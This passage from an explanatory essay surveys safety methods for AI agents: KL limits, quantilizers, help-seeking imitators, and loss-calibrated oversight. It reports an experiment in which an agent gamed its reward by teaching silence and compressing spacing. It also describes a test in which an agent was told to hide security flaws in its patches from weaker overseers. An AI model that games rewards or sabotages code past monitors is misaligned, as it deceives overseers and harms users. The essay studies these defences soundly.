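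The event can be a scientific anomaly, but reaching a particular time step for the first time also counts. An agent could imitate people until a suitable event occurred, and save its allowance for afterwards. But an agent that looks for anomalies will meet more events that are new and easy to describe, such as "a control well glows".

### A teacher who says nothing

Current systems are too weak to show the whole failure, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by Mixtral. The agent earned more reward when a second model rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and they capped the agent's total divergence from it at 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

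The agents learned to say nothing, because a student tends to stay silent when the teacher does, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. The agents used much of their allowance on the first few silences. After that, the imitator predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the allowance. The agent with an allowance of 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the same conversation.

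In comparisons of transcripts by another language model, the untrained Mixtral teacher beat the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time and the 10-nat agent 85 per cent. In longer conversations, empty replies remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, although the divergence allowed per word was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per word.

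An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the model of human teachers but moved much further from real teachers.

In the experiment, an agent redirected an imitator into behaviour that the imitator then continued. The experiment did not test the effect of an unprecedented event. It also left open whether near-optimal behaviour is usually simple, as the theorem requires, because silence is simple for reasons particular to it, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

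### From KL limits to quantilizers

Cohen and colleagues call quantilization "closely related" to their subject but prove nothing about it. Part of their result still applies to quantilizers, because their proof shows that the twins hold at least 2⁻ᴸ of the imitator's weight. If a whole-plan quantilizer treats each program as a plan and uses a q of 2⁻ᴸ or less, the twins fill its top fraction unless other plans score even better. Either way, it always draws a near-optimal plan, which its designers wanted to avoid.

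A milder quantilizer does much better than an agent with a KL limit, because the KL limit restricts only an average. With L = 200 and an allowance of 6.6 bits, which corresponds to q = 0.01, the KL-limited agent can randomize once, behaving like a twin with probability 3.3 per cent and otherwise imitating. Its divergence is then at most 3.3 per cent of 200 bits, which is within its allowance. If the twins hold no more than the guaranteed 2⁻²⁰⁰ of the weight, the quantilizer behaves like a twin less than once in 10⁵⁸ tries.

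But 2⁻ᴸ is only the minimum weight the imitator can give to dangerous plans. A badly informed model may give them far more, as the uniform guess did in the table, and then even q = 0.01 offers little protection. The theorem doesn't show how much weight a real model would give them.

Stepwise quantilizers are more exposed, because their selection adds up over a programme. An agent allowed one bit of selection per action could accumulate 200 bits over 200 actions, if it could reach the dangerous plan through many small choices. Later actions might need less selection, because each strange action raises the probability the imitator assigns to more of them, as happened with the silent teacher. The two allowances in the experiment correspond to q values of about one in 22,000 and one in 485 million for a whole conversation. Both select far more strongly than q = 0.01 applied once, but a stepwise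 agent with q = 0.01 would reach the larger allowance of 20 nats in five decisions.

### What people do with strange results

A defender of the quantilizer can reply that the model doesn't need records of glowing wells, because people have general habits for dealing with strange results. They suspect the equipment, repeat the test and ask a colleague. The scientists Dunbar recorded first blamed the method for 88 per cent of their unexpected results. Penzias and Wilson had never seen their excess noise before, but responded with ordinary troubleshooting. A model that has learned these habits could reasonably predict how people would respond to an observation that nobody has made.

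This reply works well for the most common responses but less well for rare, reckless ones, which matter most to the bound. If a designer has n records of how people responded to surprises, and none was reckless, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Even if nobody had responded recklessly to any of Dunbar's 223 unexpected results, the human rate could still be as high as 1.3 per cent. With q = 0.01, the ceiling would be above 100 per cent. To keep it at 1 per cent, the designer would need about 30,000 recorded surprises with no reckless responses. Those records would also have to be a fair guide to how people treat a glowing well.

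The familiar precautions also offer no further guidance if the glow returns in every repeat and the colleagues are equally puzzled. The next decision is then as unprecedented as before. A quantilizer may drop these precautions anyway if they score badly.

### Asking when the models disagree

Designers could instead have the agent ask for help when it is unsure how likely a human is to take each action, but not merely because humans act in different ways. This requires several models of human behaviour. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that considers every model with a substantial share of the current weight. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the human demonstrator to act instead.

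Suppose two models fit the laboratory's records equally well. After the glow, one gives a 90 per cent chance of repeating the assay and a 10 per cent chance of sealing the room, while the other gives the reverse. The average for each action is 50 per cent. The imitator uses the lower figure for each action, 10 per cent, and asks for help the remaining 80 per cent of the time. If both models had given 50 per cent to each action, it would never ask.

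This rule can restore the quantilizer's bound. The agent first asks for help with a probability equal to the leftover. Otherwise, it quantilizes over the lowered shares, scaled up to add to one. Its chance of taking any action itself is then at most the lowered share divided by q. As long as the true human shares are among the models considered, the lowered share never exceeds the true one, so the agent takes each action at most 1/q times as often as a human would. In the ten-litre example, this brings the chance back down to at most one in 10,000. The designers have to keep the request for help outside the ranking, or the quantilizer might drop it for scoring badly. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for KL limits and describe the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

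The imitator asks for help less often as time goes on. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, taken over all time steps, has a finite expected value. In their small simulation, an imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million models of the human agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The proof guarantees far less. If the models start with equal weight, its upper limit on the expected sum of cubes is about 10⁵⁰.

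The main weakness is the assumption that the true human policy is among the models. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic in many settings. If every model wrongly predicts that technicians would mix ten litres, there is no disagreement for the imitator to detect. Nobody knows how to run the exact method at the scale of a modern language model either. A collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the collection covers all the important possibilities.

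Asking a human also passes the decision to someone who has never seen a glowing well. The answer is human behaviour by definition, so it doesn't loosen the bound, but it may still be a bad decision.

### Caution that adjusts to losses

An agent could also adjust its caution according to what goes wrong, without predicting human behaviour at all. In Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, an agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe baseline such as doing nothing. A group of overseers, which may be weaker models, scores each action. The penalty D(a) is the total difference between the overseers' scores for action a and their scores for the baseline. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

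U(a) − λD(a)

where U(a) is its own score and λ is its level of caution. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1. It then adds η × (loss − α) to λ, where α is the average loss that the designers will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. Harm makes the agent more cautious, and a run of safe actions makes it less so.

Let G be the gap between the starting value of λ and the level at which the agent always chooses the baseline. Overman and Bayati prove that after n decisions

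average loss ≤ α + (G/η + 1)/n

With α = 0.05, η = 0.3 and G = 3, a thousand decisions can cause a total loss of at most 61. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses, so the novelty of an observation alone doesn't invalidate it.

The new observation can still break the other assumptions. The baseline, doing nothing, must cause no loss in any situation, but it is dangerous if the glowing solvent is about to catch fire. The overseers must also score every other action differently from the baseline. If they have never seen a glow, they may score a harmful response almost the same as doing nothing, which makes G very large and the guarantee weak. Finally, someone has to observe the losses. The proof allows for random errors and limited delays, but not for harm that nobody notices, which a quantilizer's bound is meant to cover.

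The guarantee also applies only to the average loss. One disaster in a thousand decisions adds just 0.001 to that average, well within a target of 0.05. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Because the method learns from losses, it can't prevent the first one. In their worst-case example, with the figures above, the agent would take a harmful action 11 times in a row before becoming cautious enough to stop.

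Within its assumptions, the method performed well. Overman and Bayati had an AI agent write patches for 300 real software problems, and half the time secretly told it to hide a security flaw in its most thorough patch. Ten weaker overseers, each given only four other files for context, reviewed every patch. With a target of 5 per cent, the method accepted flawed patches for 5.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 55 per cent without oversight. It solved only 14.3 per cent of the problems, compared with 29 per cent without oversight and 12 per cent if it always chose the baseline.

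In a further test, the share of problems with sabotage attempts jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. The method's rate of flawed patches during this period was 6.1 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent for an adjustable majority vote among the overseers. This is good evidence that the method works when the frequency of a familiar danger changes suddenly. The glowing well, however, would be an unfamiliar danger, and there might be no safe baseline for it.

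### Fission

So far the danger has come from a gap between the agent and the people it imitates. The discovery of nuclear fission shows that an unprecedented observation can be dangerous without any such gap. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were in Berlin identifying the substances that form when neutrons strike uranium. They believed one was radium. Radium behaves much like barium, so they used barium to carry it out of solution and then tried to separate the two by repeated crystallization, a standard method in their field. The separation failed because the supposed radium was itself barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium.

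No accepted theory allowed for this. Hahn and Strassmann repeated their tests, as careful scientists do, and Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a physicist and longtime colleague who had fled Germany that summer. Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split and released a great deal of energy. The news reached the United States in January 1939, and several laboratories confirmed the effect within days. By spring, groups in Paris and New York had found that fission also releases neutrons, which might split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan six and a half years after the failed separation.

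A quantilizer with q = 1, which only imitates, could have done everything that Hahn and Strassmann did. Almost any nuclear physicist who heard the result wanted to pursue it, so an agent would have needed hardly any selection to do the same. The guarantee limits the agent's risk to 1/q times the human risk, which was already close to certainty here. If the chance that some group would pursue fission within a year was 90 per cent, the limit for an agent with that baseline is 90 per cent at q = 1, and it excludes nothing at q = 0.9 or below.

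The precautions would not have helped much either. Repeating the tests made the result more convincing, and consulting a colleague produced the explanation that let others build on it. A physicist, if asked what to do next, would probably have advised an agent to continue. A system that adjusted its caution to observed losses would have recorded no losses for years.

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade others to keep the neutron results secret, but the Paris group published. His task was difficult partly because every group able to publish the results had to stay silent. If there had been 100 such groups, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them would have done so was only 0.6 per cent. An agent in one of those laboratories could have been exactly as cautious as its colleagues and barely changed the outcome.
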